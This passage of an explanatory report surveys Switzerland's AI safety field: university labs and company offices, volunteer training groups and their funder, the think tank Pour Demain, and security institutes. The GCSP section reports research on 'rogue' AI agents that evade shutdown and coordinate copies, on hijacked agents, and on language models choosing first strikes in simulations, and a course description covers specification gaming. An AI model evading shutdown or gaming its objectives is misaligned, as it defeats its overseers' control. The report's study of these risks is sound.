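There is less evidence that the offices draw supervisors away from universities. Losing a supervisor would do more lasting damage than losing a graduate, because a professor trains many doctoral students over a career. The known cases are mixed. Tramèr moved in the other direction, spending a year at Google Brain after his doctorate before he joined ETH, according to the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. Fleuret is both a professor at the University of Geneva and a research scientist at Meta, which keeps him at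 the university but presumably leaves him less time for students. Andriushchenko left Switzerland, but for a research institute in Germany. Swiss universities that want to keep people like him have to compete with well-funded institutes abroad as well as with companies.

Restrictions on publishing are harder to observe. A company can stop an employee or intern from publishing a result that embarrasses it or helps its competitors. Rando's papers show that Meta let some research on attacks be published, but not how often companies refuse, since a blocked paper leaves no public trace. The risk of a paper being blocked is probably greatest for research on unreleased models, which outsiders can't repeat.

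Close relations with a company may also make researchers less willing to criticise it. In Calculemus' *Frontier talks*, Andrei Baroian, a visiting student in Tramèr's lab, recalls that everyone there was a big fan of Claude and Anthropic, "almost as a culture". Baroian links this to the lab's focus on security, which suggests that members admire Anthropic's work on the subject. This is one visitor's impression and doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, and the lab has published attacks that work on leading companies' models. The more plausible danger is that close relations influence which topics researchers choose. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic has more reason to study prompt injection, which the company wants solved, than to study whether the company keeps its safety promises.

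### A loss to Switzerland or to safety research?

Krause considers the trend a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, for which it matters little whether a graduate works for Google in Zurich or in California. On its website About Switzerland, the foreign ministry is more positive and credits the country's innovation ecosystem with attracting researchers from abroad. Greater Zurich Area (2026) ranks Zurich second in Europe for its density of AI engineers. Both organizations want to promote the country, and the universities could be short of people even if Zurich has a high density of engineers.

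The effect on safety research can differ from the effect on Switzerland or its universities. A graduate who moves from Tramèr's lab to a safety team at Anthropic can study models that no university has access to and may influence how the company trains them. This could do more for safety than another few years at ETH, where researchers have built defences that companies have been slow to adopt. The same graduate could instead join the multimodal team in Zurich and help make models more capable. They would still pay taxes in Switzerland and work near its universities, but safety research would lose someone who had trained for years to do it.

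The argument for keeping some of these people at universities is that someone has to check the companies' claims. Company employees helped Nasr and colleagues re-examine published defences, so independence is not always necessary. But a company decides what its staff may test and publish, and a university with few experienced researchers would struggle to do the work that companies don't allow.

### What data would settle the matter

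The safety groups at ETH and EPFL are small enough that someone could record by hand each graduate's first employer, the city, and whether the job is mainly about safety. To be useful, the record would have to start several years before December 2024, when OpenAI announced its Zurich office. Suppose that eight in ten graduates joined companies both before and after that date, but that most used to move abroad and now stay in Zurich. The offices would then have changed where graduates live, but not how many leave university research. If the share joining companies had instead risen from four in ten to eight in ten, it would be more likely that the offices were drawing people out of university research.

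Salaries and demand for AI researchers have risen everywhere in the same period, so the count would need a comparison group. EPFL in Lausanne is one candidate because it is about two hours from Zurich by train, although its graduates can move there. With only a few safety doctorates a year, one or two unusual careers could also change the result. Interviews would help, particularly with graduates who turned down an academic post or a job abroad.

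The companies could publish how many of their Zurich staff work mainly on safety, how many interns they take from Swiss universities, and how many of those interns' papers they delay or block. ETH and EPFL could ask for these figures when they accept a company's money or agree to joint supervision.

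## How do newcomers in Switzerland get into AI safety work?

Newcomers who don't start in a university lab mostly learn about AI safety through volunteer groups, which may offer a reading group, a few evenings of teaching or a conference. Longer training often means going abroad, since Switzerland's own research fellowship moved to London in 2024. Many of the groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and one American philanthropy has paid for much of their work. The groups can show that people attend and like their events, but they have much less evidence that anyone changes career as a result.

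### From Basel to London

The Effective Altruism Foundation built up the effective altruism movement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria between 2012 and 2018, from offices in Basel and Berlin. It coached leaders of local groups, advised students on careers and held a large conference in Basel in 2015. In 2013 it founded the Foundational Research Institute, which came to focus on how advanced AI might cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

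The foundation's clearest success in Swiss politics was on development aid, not AI. In 2016 it launched a ballot initiative to make the city of Zurich spend more on aid and choose projects by their effectiveness. In 2019, 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal, which the foundation expected to raise the annual budget from about $3 million to about $8 million. It estimates its direct costs at roughly $25,000. Its other ballot initiatives were about animals and food. People in this network took their AI work to another country, even though they knew how to win a Swiss vote.

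According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), the foundation gave up community building in 2018 and then moved to London, mostly for staffing reasons. It hoped to attract and keep researchers more easily there and to work with others in London and Oxford. The research institute took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020 and became independent of the foundation in late 2021. The Basel foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024.

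Effective altruists founded an association in Geneva in 2015 and another in Zurich in 2016, and the two later merged into Effective Altruism (EA) Switzerland. It has about 200 active members, two full-time organisers and local groups in five cities. It also supports groups that work only on AI safety.

### The groups in Zurich and Lausanne

Zurich AI Safety began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA) and has organised talks and courses since 2022. Seven volunteers ran it in early 2026. It offers a lecture series, a paper reading group, an introductory course and coworking days in a shared office. Attendance varies. An *AI Safety Intro Evening* at ETH, which advertised a six-week course, drew 53 people, while nine signed up for a summer meetup listed in ZAIA's *AI Futures Unplugged*.

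In spring 2026 the group advertised for a full-time director at CHF 75,000 a year, just over a quarter of the lowest salary in the range Anthropic was then advertising in Zurich. The director would give career advice, approach experienced staff at companies such as Google, and look for ways to contribute to the Geneva summit. The post was to start in May 2026 and had funding for 14 months, until about the time of the summit.

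Safe AI Lausanne is an EPFL student association that also belongs to the local effective altruism group, according to *AI Horizons*, its announcement of a panel discussion in March 2024. The speakers included two EPFL professors and a co-head of the Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on AI governance. The same group appears to have published *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* under another name, Lausanne AI Alignment. The hackathon gave newcomers 48 hours to find failures that arise only when several AI systems interact. Participants whose examples fitted into a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation could become co-authors, an unusually quick way to get a first publication.

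Most activities are modest. In March 2026, Safe AI Lausanne started its *AI Safety Reading Group*, a fortnightly discussion of research papers open to people of any background. Seven people came to one session. A longer course, a Swiss bootcamp in 2023, combined lessons on deep learning with lectures, paper readings and presentations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp AI Safety Bootcamp*.

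### Four evenings or nine weeks

Fellowships vary widely in how much training they provide. The *AI Safety Fellowship* held at EPFL in March and April 2026 had sixteen participants and consisted of four 90-minute sessions on Thursday evenings. In each session, participants read for 40 minutes, then held a structured technical discussion. There was no homework, and the organisers provided a free dinner.

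The course began by explaining why aligning a model differs from debugging a program. The second evening covered the limits of training a model on human ratings of its answers, and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose. The course took six hours, including two hours and 40 minutes of reading. That is enough time for students to find out whether the subject interests them, but not to prepare them for research.

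The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran an eight-week, full-time research fellowship in person in Geneva from 3 July to 27 August 2023. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (2023) particularly wanted people interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organisations, but it also accepted technical projects. Applications closed on 16 April, and the organisers planned to send final decisions by 28 April.

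The initiative then became Pivotal Research (2024) and moved to London, where it ran its fourth fellowship for nine weeks. Fellows could work on technical AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity, with an experienced mentor and support from research managers. A student in Geneva could still apply, but would now spend the summer meeting researchers and employers in London rather than diplomats in Geneva.

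### From a discussion group to a job

The Zurich AI Safety Day, a conference at ETH on 27 September 2025, is the best-documented case of a discussion group leading to something larger. According to the organisers' account, *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, it started as an idea in a discussion group run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. More than 200 people came, and Zurich AI Safety later cited the event's success when it advertised for a director. The group helped to create a paid job, though the job is to bring more people into the field rather than to do research or policy work.

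The careers of individual researchers suggest that newcomers enter the field more through university labs. Peter Nutter, a master's student in computer science at ETH, worked with Andreas Krause's and Florian Tramèr's groups on detecting deception in language models. ERA Fellowship's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists Nutter as a participant in its programme, based in Cambridge, England.

Abra Ganz moved from technical research into policy. Ganz studied adversarial robustness at ETH, did technical research at MIT, and worked at Yale on using physical infrastructure to govern digital systems. According to CARMA's *Our Team*, Ganz now leads a team there that studies how advanced AI will change relations between states and companies. Nutter's and Ganz's biographies both present university research as preparation for the next step, and neither mentions a Swiss reading group. Either of them may have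 attended one anyway, but their careers are better evidence for the value of a research position than of a community group.

### What the conference survey can show

The Zurich AI Safety Day had more than 350 applicants. The organisers aimed for 40% newcomers to AI safety and got 36.5%. The programme had 14 talks and workshops and a fair with more than 20 organisations. BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* advertised all the exhibitors, including the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Apollo Research, as hiring or looking for collaborators.

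The 85 people who answered the survey, 34% of those asked, rated the day 4.63 out of 5 on average, and 80% of them said they had decided on concrete next steps because of it. That is 68 people, or 27% of the about 250 surveyed. The true share could be much higher, but people who enjoyed a conference are also more likely to fill in its questionnaire. The survey measured only intentions, and a "next step" might be a job application or just an email.

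The announcement for the next conference, *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026), nevertheless reports that 80% of all participants left with next steps for their careers. It also mentions that the 2025 event won a "Best Event" award among the Swiss AI Weeks events, but not that a local performance art group gave the award. The organisers planned a larger conference for two full days, 7 and 8 November 2026, with over 300 participants.

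The organizers of the 2025 conference acknowledge that they had one month between when their funding was confirmed and the event, and that the printed schedules they handed out were already out of date. They invited journalists and politicians, but none took part. Attracting them was not one of the main goals, but their absence suggests that the group had better connections with researchers than with AI policymakers in Bern.

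Career effects were also hard to measure in the Basel years. EAF estimates that more than 80 coaching sessions in 2018 and 2019 led to about 66 "expected impact-adjusted significant plan changes". That figure depends on its own estimate of how much good each change would do, so it is not a count of people who took new jobs. EA Switzerland was still developing a system for evaluating its work when it published its 2024 strategy.

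The Zurich organisers could learn more by asking both participants and rejected applicants what job they have a year after each event. The groups would not be perfectly comparable, because the organisers presumably picked the more promising applicants. But if both groups had moved into AI safety at the same rate, it would be hard to credit the conference with the participants' moves.

### Dependence on one funder

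Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the funder behind most of these programmes. It paid for the Zurich AI Safety Day and made the following grants, using its own conversions into dollars:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | Summer fellowship (two grants) | $286,500 | Geneva |
| Pivotal Research | 2024 summer fellowship | $395,608 | London |
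| EA Switzerland | Shared office for work on AI safety and other global risks | $101,426 | Zurich |
| Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp | 2023 bootcamp | $51,248 | Switzerland |

The grants total about $835,000. Nearly half of that is the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024*, which funded the fellowship after it had left Switzerland. The earlier grants to the Geneva programme and the grant for the Zurich office came from the same budget, which is meant to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. EAF had also received nearly $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation*.

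Other funds within the movement are less independent of Open Philanthropy than their names suggest. EA Switzerland reports that Open Philanthropy provided 80–90% of the money for two of the main programmes that fund community building. If Open Philanthropy changed its priorities, Swiss groups could lose several sources of income at once. It may also influence whom they hire. The last step in Zurich AI Safety's search for a director was an hour-long call between the candidate and the group's main funder.

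EA Switzerland asks in its strategy whether it would end up serving its funders' preferences even if it disagreed with them, and whether that would be "legitimate". It responds by devoting about 60% of its effort to the general principles of effective altruism and 40% to particular causes such as AI safety, so that members can reach their own conclusions. This helps protect members' freedom to disagree but does less to protect the organisation's budget. EA Switzerland also thinks wealthy residents could fund local projects, and Zurich AI Safety expects its director to raise money for the period after the first grant.

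### A narrow pool of recruits

Most of the events take place at ETH or EPFL, partly for practical reasons. Zurich AI Safety could reserve rooms at ETH, mostly for free, before it had any funding, because it had a recognised student organisation there. It advertised for a director to advise students at ETH and the University of Zurich and staff at Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to Netzwoche, Google looks for recruits in the same places, through a student club's hackathons and meetups.

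Personal networks can narrow the pool further. Pivotal Research offered $100 for recommending a candidate it then contacted and accepted. This is a cheap way to find good applicants, but people tend to recommend others like themselves. EA Switzerland acknowledges a related risk that members of single-cause groups may come to treat the cause as part of their identity and slip into groupthink.

The groups have made some effort to reach other people. The Lausanne reading group accepts all backgrounds, and the Zurich conference had sessions on governance and careers as well as technical research. Early-career professionals were the largest group at the conference, at only about a quarter of participants. Language may be a greater obstacle to policy work, because persuading members of parliament in Bern usually requires German or French. EA Switzerland estimates that more than 80% of its community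 comes from abroad, and Zurich AI Safety required its director to speak fluent English but listed German only as desirable.

### Who leaves and who stays

The organisations' moves to London make it look as if Switzerland trains people for other countries. Zurich AI Safety could add to this, because it plans to offer career advice that includes referring people to ERA in Cambridge and to MATS, a research training programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. Someone who completes such a programme gains a professional network abroad and may find a job through it.

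EA Switzerland describes nearly the opposite problem. In its experience, people who settle in Switzerland seldom leave, because salaries and living standards are high. It cites a 2022 survey of effective altruists in which almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as had been born there. It worries that the country has too few organisations where these people could work on the problems they care about, so many take well-paid jobs at companies such as Google, Meta or IBM instead.

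Both accounts may be right, since an organisation can move to London while most of its former members stay in Zurich and work on something else. More local safety jobs would help keep trained people in the field, but Swiss work permit rules would prevent some of them from taking one. For its director post, Zurich AI Safety could only consider Swiss, EU or EFTA citizens and people who already had a Swiss work permit.

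## What does the think tank Pour Demain do, and with what effect?

Pour Demain writes recommendations on AI policy for Swiss, EU and international bodies, and also works to prevent accidents with dangerous viruses. It offers policy jobs of a kind that EA Switzerland considers too scarce in the country. It has published studies, written for the press and gained a seat in an OECD expert group. There is much less evidence that its proposals have changed Swiss law or EU rules, partly because politicians and officials rarely record whose ideas they adopted.

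### From a Swiss to a European think tank

Pour Demain has worked on AI since at least 2022, when David Marti and Luca Schaufelberger wrote a white paper for it on monitoring AI. Marti has a background in physics, data science and technology policy, and previously worked at the Federal Office for the Environment and for a renewable energy company. OECD and RegHorizon profiles of Marti from his time as AI programme manager describe Pour Demain as a Swiss think tank.

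Pour Demain has since become a "European think tank", according to Weblaw's *David Marti*, which lists publications up to July 2024. Marti is now its AI policy lead and has a team. Its work has changed too. Jimmy Farrell co-leads its EU AI policy and writes recommendations on general-purpose models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*. Farrell previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection. That experience is useful to a lobbyist, but Farrell was working for the parliament at the time, so that work can't count as Pour Demain's influence on the law.

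EU policy is a sensible subject for a Swiss group concerned about the most capable models. The AI Act places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models, whereas the planned Swiss act is mostly about rights. A recommendation that the EU adopted would therefore affect OpenAI and Google directly. But EU politicians don't answer to Swiss voters, and they hear from many larger organisations. Calling itself European may help Pour Demain a little with the first problem.

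### Monitoring AI and certifying it

The 2022 white paper was about monitoring AI to use its opportunities and reduce its risks. Marti and Schaufelberger also argued in the newspaper NZZ on 14 November 2022 that Switzerland needed a clearer view of AI. This was about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they raised the subject before most politicians had reason to think about it.

In 2023 Pour Demain studied the use of AI in critical infrastructure, interviewing experts from 38 Swiss organisations in energy and health care. Its paper *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland* predicts that both sectors will adopt AI rapidly, and lists benefits including more personalised treatment, less work for medical staff and a more resilient power grid.

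The experts were less sure who would be liable for an automated decision, and how to keep AI systems fair, secure and under control. They also saw a lack of AI evaluation schemes and certificates like those common for other technology in their industries. A grid operator buying a transformer can ask for proof that it meets set standards. If no such scheme exists for a model that helps control the grid, the operator has to test the model itself or trust the seller.

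The difficulty of filling this gap depends on the type of model. A certificate for a model that forecasts electricity demand could state how large its errors may be under given conditions. The ETH research suggests that writing one for a language model that reads emails and operates other software is much harder. A useful scheme would probably have to cover the surrounding software too, including what the model is allowed to do without human approval.

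Interviews can show what worries the people who run hospitals and power companies, but they are a poor way to measure how often AI fails there. Experts who agree to discuss AI may also know more about it than their colleagues elsewhere. The study is most useful as a list of problems that a larger survey or tests could measure. It mainly covers organisations that use AI, so it is more relevant to the government's interest in safe use than to concerns about what frontier developers are building.

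Marti later wrote an article on the origin, content and prospects of the Council of Europe's AI Convention. The legal journal Jusletter IT published it on 4 July 2024, less than two months after the treaty's adoption and well before Switzerland decided to ratify it. Such an article can help lawyers and officials while few others have read the treaty closely, even if it doesn't persuade them of anything.

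### Accidents in virus laboratories

Pour Demain's work outside AI includes biosecurity, which aims to prevent accidents and misuse involving dangerous organisms. The two subjects overlap where AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Laurent Bächler, who manages the biosecurity programme, wants three changes in Switzerland. Every laboratory's biosafety officer would have to take a course. Staff would be able to report accidents without being punished, and the authorities would publish the statistics, as in Canada. An independent national inspectorate would check laboratories, like the one that already checks nuclear plants.

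Bächler and Schmolke debated the need for such measures in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*. Bächler cites more than 300 documented laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and notes that many accidents go unrecorded. The greater worry is an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous. Bächler cites an estimate by the Harvard professor Marc Lipsitch that the release of such an influenza virus could kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. The estimate shows how bad an accident could be, but its range is too wide to give much idea of the likely toll.

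Mirco Schmolke, a virologist at the University of Geneva, replies that Swiss researchers already need a permit to work with highly dangerous pathogens, and that independent experts first review the risks of each project. Such experiments can also show how a virus adapts to a new host, which computer models and safer viruses show only partly.

The two disagree most directly about inspections. Bächler claims that some high-security laboratories go for years without one, while Schmolke describes regular, independent inspections of safety-relevant equipment such as air filters. Both could be right if specialists test the equipment regularly but the authorities seldom inspect the laboratory as a whole. Publishing inspection records would settle this and cost less than a new inspectorate.

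Bächler also mentions that the National Council and the Federal Council commissioned a review in 2023 of how Switzerland supervises these laboratories. The review shows that politicians took the subject seriously, but Bächler doesn't credit Pour Demain with it.

### How a small group reaches politicians

The Swiss parliament usually meets for four three-week sessions a year, and most members have other jobs. They have little staff to help them read long reports, so they benefit from a think tank that can explain a subject in half an hour and suggest wording for a motion. Each member can give two people a pass to the parliament building. This makes personal contact unusually valuable, but companies and business federations can use the same methods and have more money.

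In October 2026, Bühlmann reported in *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* that just under 30 members of the two chambers, or about one in eight, had joined a new parliamentary group on AI. The American software company Salesforce and swissAI, an association of AI users, support the group and supply expertise, topics and practical examples. The agency Farner Consulting runs its secretariat. The supporters have no vote, and the members set the group's political direction, but the supporters help decide what the members learn about by supplying topics and examples. The group plans about two events a year during parliamentary sessions, as well as visits to companies.

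Other organisations can apply to become supporters. One event on severe risks in this group might be more useful to Pour Demain than several reports, because the audience would include people from different parties who had already chosen to spend time on AI. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants parliament to understand the technology before it decides on rules.

Marti sits in the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability, where the OECD lists Marti as a "business" representative, although Marti comes from a think tank. Members can comment on draft guidance, and they meet officials from many countries. Membership shows only that the OECD considered Marti worth hearing. One would have to compare drafts to find out whether Marti's comments changed the guidance.

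Pour Demain co-wrote the Centre for Future Generations' briefing *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025* (2025) with the Centre, RAND Europe, the Pandemic Action Network and IBBIS, an organisation that works on biosecurity in the life sciences. An EU official who has never heard of Pour Demain may read such a briefing because RAND's name is on it. However, all five organisations have to agree on the text, and none of them can easily take credit for its success.

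Newspaper articles reach more people but give the author little control over what happens next. They work best when a politician is already looking for an idea, and in November 2022 probably no politician was looking for one about AI monitoring.

### What happened to three of its proposals

The best evidence of Pour Demain's influence would be an official report that cites one of its proposals, a politician who credits the proposal, or a law that uses wording found only in the proposal. Government action soon after a proposal is weaker evidence, because several groups often recommend similar things and the government may have its own reasons to act.

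The call for monitoring has had little visible result. Monitoring AI can mean recording where organisations use it, testing what new models can do or collecting reports of accidents. Pour Demain may have influenced OFCOM's survey of October 2026, which is a step towards recording use, but the survey covers the measures of federal offices and came almost four years after the white paper. Nobody in the federal government is responsible for testing new models, at least the most capable ones.

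The infrastructure study has a more promising successor in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Energieversorgung* (Holles and Fulterer-Burkart, 2025), a 113-page report on how AI affects the security of Switzerland's energy supply. The Federal Office of Energy commissioned it from the consultancy Eraneos. The report appeared in April 2025, about two years after Pour Demain's interviews, and covers one of the same two sectors. The energy office belongs to the same department, DETEC, as Marti's former employer, the environment office, so officials may have known of Pour Demain's study.

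But the energy office had good reasons of its own to commission this report. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the electricity supply, and Switzerland's grid is closely connected to its neighbours' grids. The timing therefore isn't evidence either way about Pour Demain's influence. A better test will come in spring 2027 with the draft Swiss AI bill. If it includes certificates or clearer liability for AI in hospitals and power companies, researchers could compare its explanatory report with the 2023 study.

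Pour Demain's influence on the EU's Code of Practice is hard to trace because so many people contributed to it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code covers the models that Farrell works on, but many other groups also made recommendations about those models, and AI companies commented too. To claim credit for a sentence in the code, Pour Demain would have to show that it proposed the sentence, that earlier drafts lacked it and that few others had asked for it. Without that evidence, it can claim only to have taken part in the wider debate.

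The same problem arises with the Geneva summit. The government invited the foundation ICT4Peace to help prepare for it, and the foundation collected ideas at a roundtable and through an online form. *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), the foundation's report, draws on 55 written submissions, of which 52 answered the questions in substance. The submissions were collected under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot trace a theme in the report back to Pour Demain or anyone else.

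ICT4Peace (2026) sent the report to the government's Tripartite platform on 13 April, four months before the Federal Council announced the summit's theme. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, the German abbreviation for OFCOM, 2026) lists two official priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These are broad enough that almost every contributor could recognise their own concerns in them. The de Ventura motion is far more specific, asking for work on a binding agreement about severe risks, but a motion names the members who sign it, not whoever suggested it.

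### Who should pay for lobbying on AI risk?

A few wealthy donors fund much of the policy work on severe AI risks. One is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.3 million in grants, of which about 86% went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Simon Institute in Geneva was to receive $400,000. Pour Demain isn't on the published list, but the list omits some grants and doesn't cover earlier rounds or other donors.

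Critics object that this lets a handful of people choose which dangers politicians hear about. A donor may also have a financial interest in AI companies, as Tallinn does, and some of the evaluators come from the field they fund. Two of the six evaluators in the fund's main track lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which itself applied for funding, though nearly all of the $1.6 million recommended for it came from a track they didn't evaluate. Critics also argue that warnings about future catastrophes distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination.

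Defenders reply that somebody has to pay for this work, and that those who would suffer from a future catastrophe can't form an association and collect fees. Companies, by contrast, can pay for lobbying out of their revenue, and they profit directly if it succeeds. Philanthropists also support groups with other priorities. More than half of the organisations funded by the European AI & Society Fund work on social and environmental justice, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

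The charge of distraction doesn't fit Pour Demain's Swiss work very well, since for its largest known study of AI it asked hospitals and energy companies about problems they already faced. The objection about donors is harder to dismiss, because people need to know who funds a think tank even if its cause is good, particularly when it advises part-time politicians who have little time to check its claims. Publishing each donor's name and contribution would largely answer this objection, and the same rule would be just as useful for business lobbies.

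### Other Swiss voices

Pour Demain competes for attention with business associations and rights groups. RegHorizon's *Our Diverse Expert Community* once listed Judith Bellaiche as both a member of the National Council and chief executive of Swico, the association of the Swiss digital industry. Such an association could have its chief executive file a motion, whereas Pour Demain must persuade a member to do so. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland is closer to Pour Demain in its methods. Its policy manager, Angela Müller, also led policy work for AlgorithmWatch as a whole, so it too connected Swiss and EU debates. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland focuses on how automated decisions affect people, such as when they apply for a job or a benefit. The government's planned rules on transparency and non-discrimination are closer to that agenda than to severe risks, although the AI Convention would have required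 such rules regardless of either group's work.

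## What do Swiss security policy institutes say about AI?

Swiss security policy institutes write mostly about what AI means for armed forces, arms control and cyber attacks. The Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich analyses such questions for the government. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) trains officials and hosts informal diplomacy, and foraus, a membership think tank on foreign policy, crowdsources ideas. Only the GCSP has clearly treated loss of control over AI as a security problem, and its director describes the danger more urgently than its researchers do.

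### The Center for Security Studies

The CSS researches and teaches at ETH and advises officials. Its access to government is easier to prove than Pour Demain's. In a report on AI, the defence department (VBS 2019) lists a CSS study of AI and security policy among those it commissioned. But the study is marked as unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the study's advice with later policy.

The department also names some of the public papers behind the study. One is about China's high-tech ambitions, and another, by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and the CSS director Andreas Wenger, proposes a neutral hub for AI research. A neutral country could probably host scientists from rival powers more easily than the United States or China. But companies do most of the frontier research, and they have little reason to share it with a hub. The ICAIN network, which gives researchers from poorer countries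 time on Swiss supercomputers, resembles a small part of this idea, though this doesn't prove that the CSS inspired it.

The Center for Security Studies (2019) argued that the public debate on military AI focused too much on autonomous weapons. It said the balance of benefits and risks also depends on how armed forces fit AI into their organisation. For example, a commander who approves targets from a computer's list is formally in charge but may have only seconds to check each one.

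This argument has held up well. Since 2023, diplomats have widened their discussions to include AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to software that supports commanders' decisions.

*Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security* (Wenger and Fischer, 2021) addresses other scholars more than ministries. It uses Switzerland as a case and recommends borrowing concepts from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society influence each other. All these papers appeared before ChatGPT, so they could hardly have dealt with agents built on language models. In *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich*, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium profiles staff including a specialist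 in drones and arms control, which also suggests a military focus.

### The Geneva Centre for Security Policy

The GCSP is an international foundation governed by 54 member states and supported by the Swiss government. Jean-Marc Rickli, its head of global and emerging risks, sits on a board that advises the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces on digitalisation. He also represents the GCSP at the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons.

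Its most detailed recent work on AI is by Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*. They sort the military uses of AI agents by how close each one is:

| Status in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Partly autonomous cyber attacks; malware with a limited ability to adapt |
| Plausible within one to three years | Fully autonomous cyber attacks; automated military planning; influence operations run by agents |
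| Speculative, more than three years away | Weapons that carry out whole operations alone; decentralised swarms; biological risks from agents |

The paper's main argument is that there is a trade-off between autonomy and security. An agent with access to classified files and other systems can do more for its user, but an attacker who takes it over can do more harm. Restricting or monitoring the agent reduces both the danger and some of the benefit, as tests of CaMeL showed.

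Rickli and Knappe also discuss misalignment, such as an autonomous weapon that might pursue its target at the expense of civilians nearby. They call agents that misbehave outside human control "rogue", and trace the problem to causes such as outdated permissions, weak monitoring and undetected manipulation. In cyberspace, such agents could coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. The paper cites an experiment in which language models in a simulated conflict sometimes chose a first strike or used nuclear weapons.

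Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and Rickli and Knappe caution against drawing overly strong conclusions from simplified games. They also point out that a popular story, in which a US drone killed its operator in a test, described only a thought experiment. Their timing estimates are less reliable, because agents have become much more capable since April 2026, when the paper called them "rather limited in their effectiveness".

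The recommendations are mainly for organisations that use AI. Governments should set conditions for buying AI agents and keep humans in charge of them, while armed forces should attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses. An army can follow this advice without waiting for a treaty. But an army that buys a model from an American company may not be able to retrain it, so testing might reveal a dangerous tendency that only the developer can remove.

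The GCSP also publishes outside experts. In a paper for its Strategic Security Analyses series, Cummings (2026), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws lessons for AI weapons from self-driving cars. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work. Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because companies have run them on public roads for years. But an enemy would certainly try to deceive an AI weapon, a problem that self-driving cars rarely face from other drivers.

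### Ideas from the foraus workshops

In 2019, foraus and swissnex San Francisco, an outpost of Switzerland's science and innovation network, asked what a Swiss AI strategy should contain. They invited researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers, creatives and policymakers to workshops in San Francisco and Zurich. Participants developed proposals with Policy Kitchen, foraus's crowdsourcing method and platform. Engagement Migros, a fund of the retail group Migros, supported the project.

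*Switzerland to Confirm Robot as Cabinet Member* (foraus, 2019) introduces the resulting 23 proposals with a scenario set in 2026. In it, parliament elects a robot to the Federal Council, and the robot writes a popular speech from polling data and old speeches. The proposals include a global pool of open data, a label for safe "Swiss AI" and possibly a new international organisation for AI. Participants also wanted a "Global AI Exchange" at the AI for Good summit to present Switzerland as a neutral platform.

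Switzerland has since taken on much of that role as host, but foraus can't take sole credit for the idea, because the CSS proposed a neutral hub in the same year. The organisers planned to send the proposals to the federal working group on AI, which shows that they sought to influence policy but not whether they succeeded. They also acknowledged that the debate needed a much more diverse group of people.

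Crowdsourcing can bring in people officials don't normally consult, but a workshop is better at producing ideas than at testing them. A safety label for language models, for example, would be as hard to design as the certificates that experts in Pour Demain's study found lacking.

### Must autonomous weapons obey the law, or should states ban them?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva for years under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a group of governmental experts doing the detailed work. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

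Switzerland bases its position on autonomous weapons on existing humanitarian law. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions such as calling off an attack when the situation changes. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that it can do so within these rules. Rickli and Knappe note that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review new weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea might pass such a review, while a drone that hunts for fighters in a crowded city might fail.

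Compliance is hard to prove, however. Suppose a drone makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that its error rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the army would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy can change its tactics. The army would also be checking, often in secret, a weapon it wants to buy.

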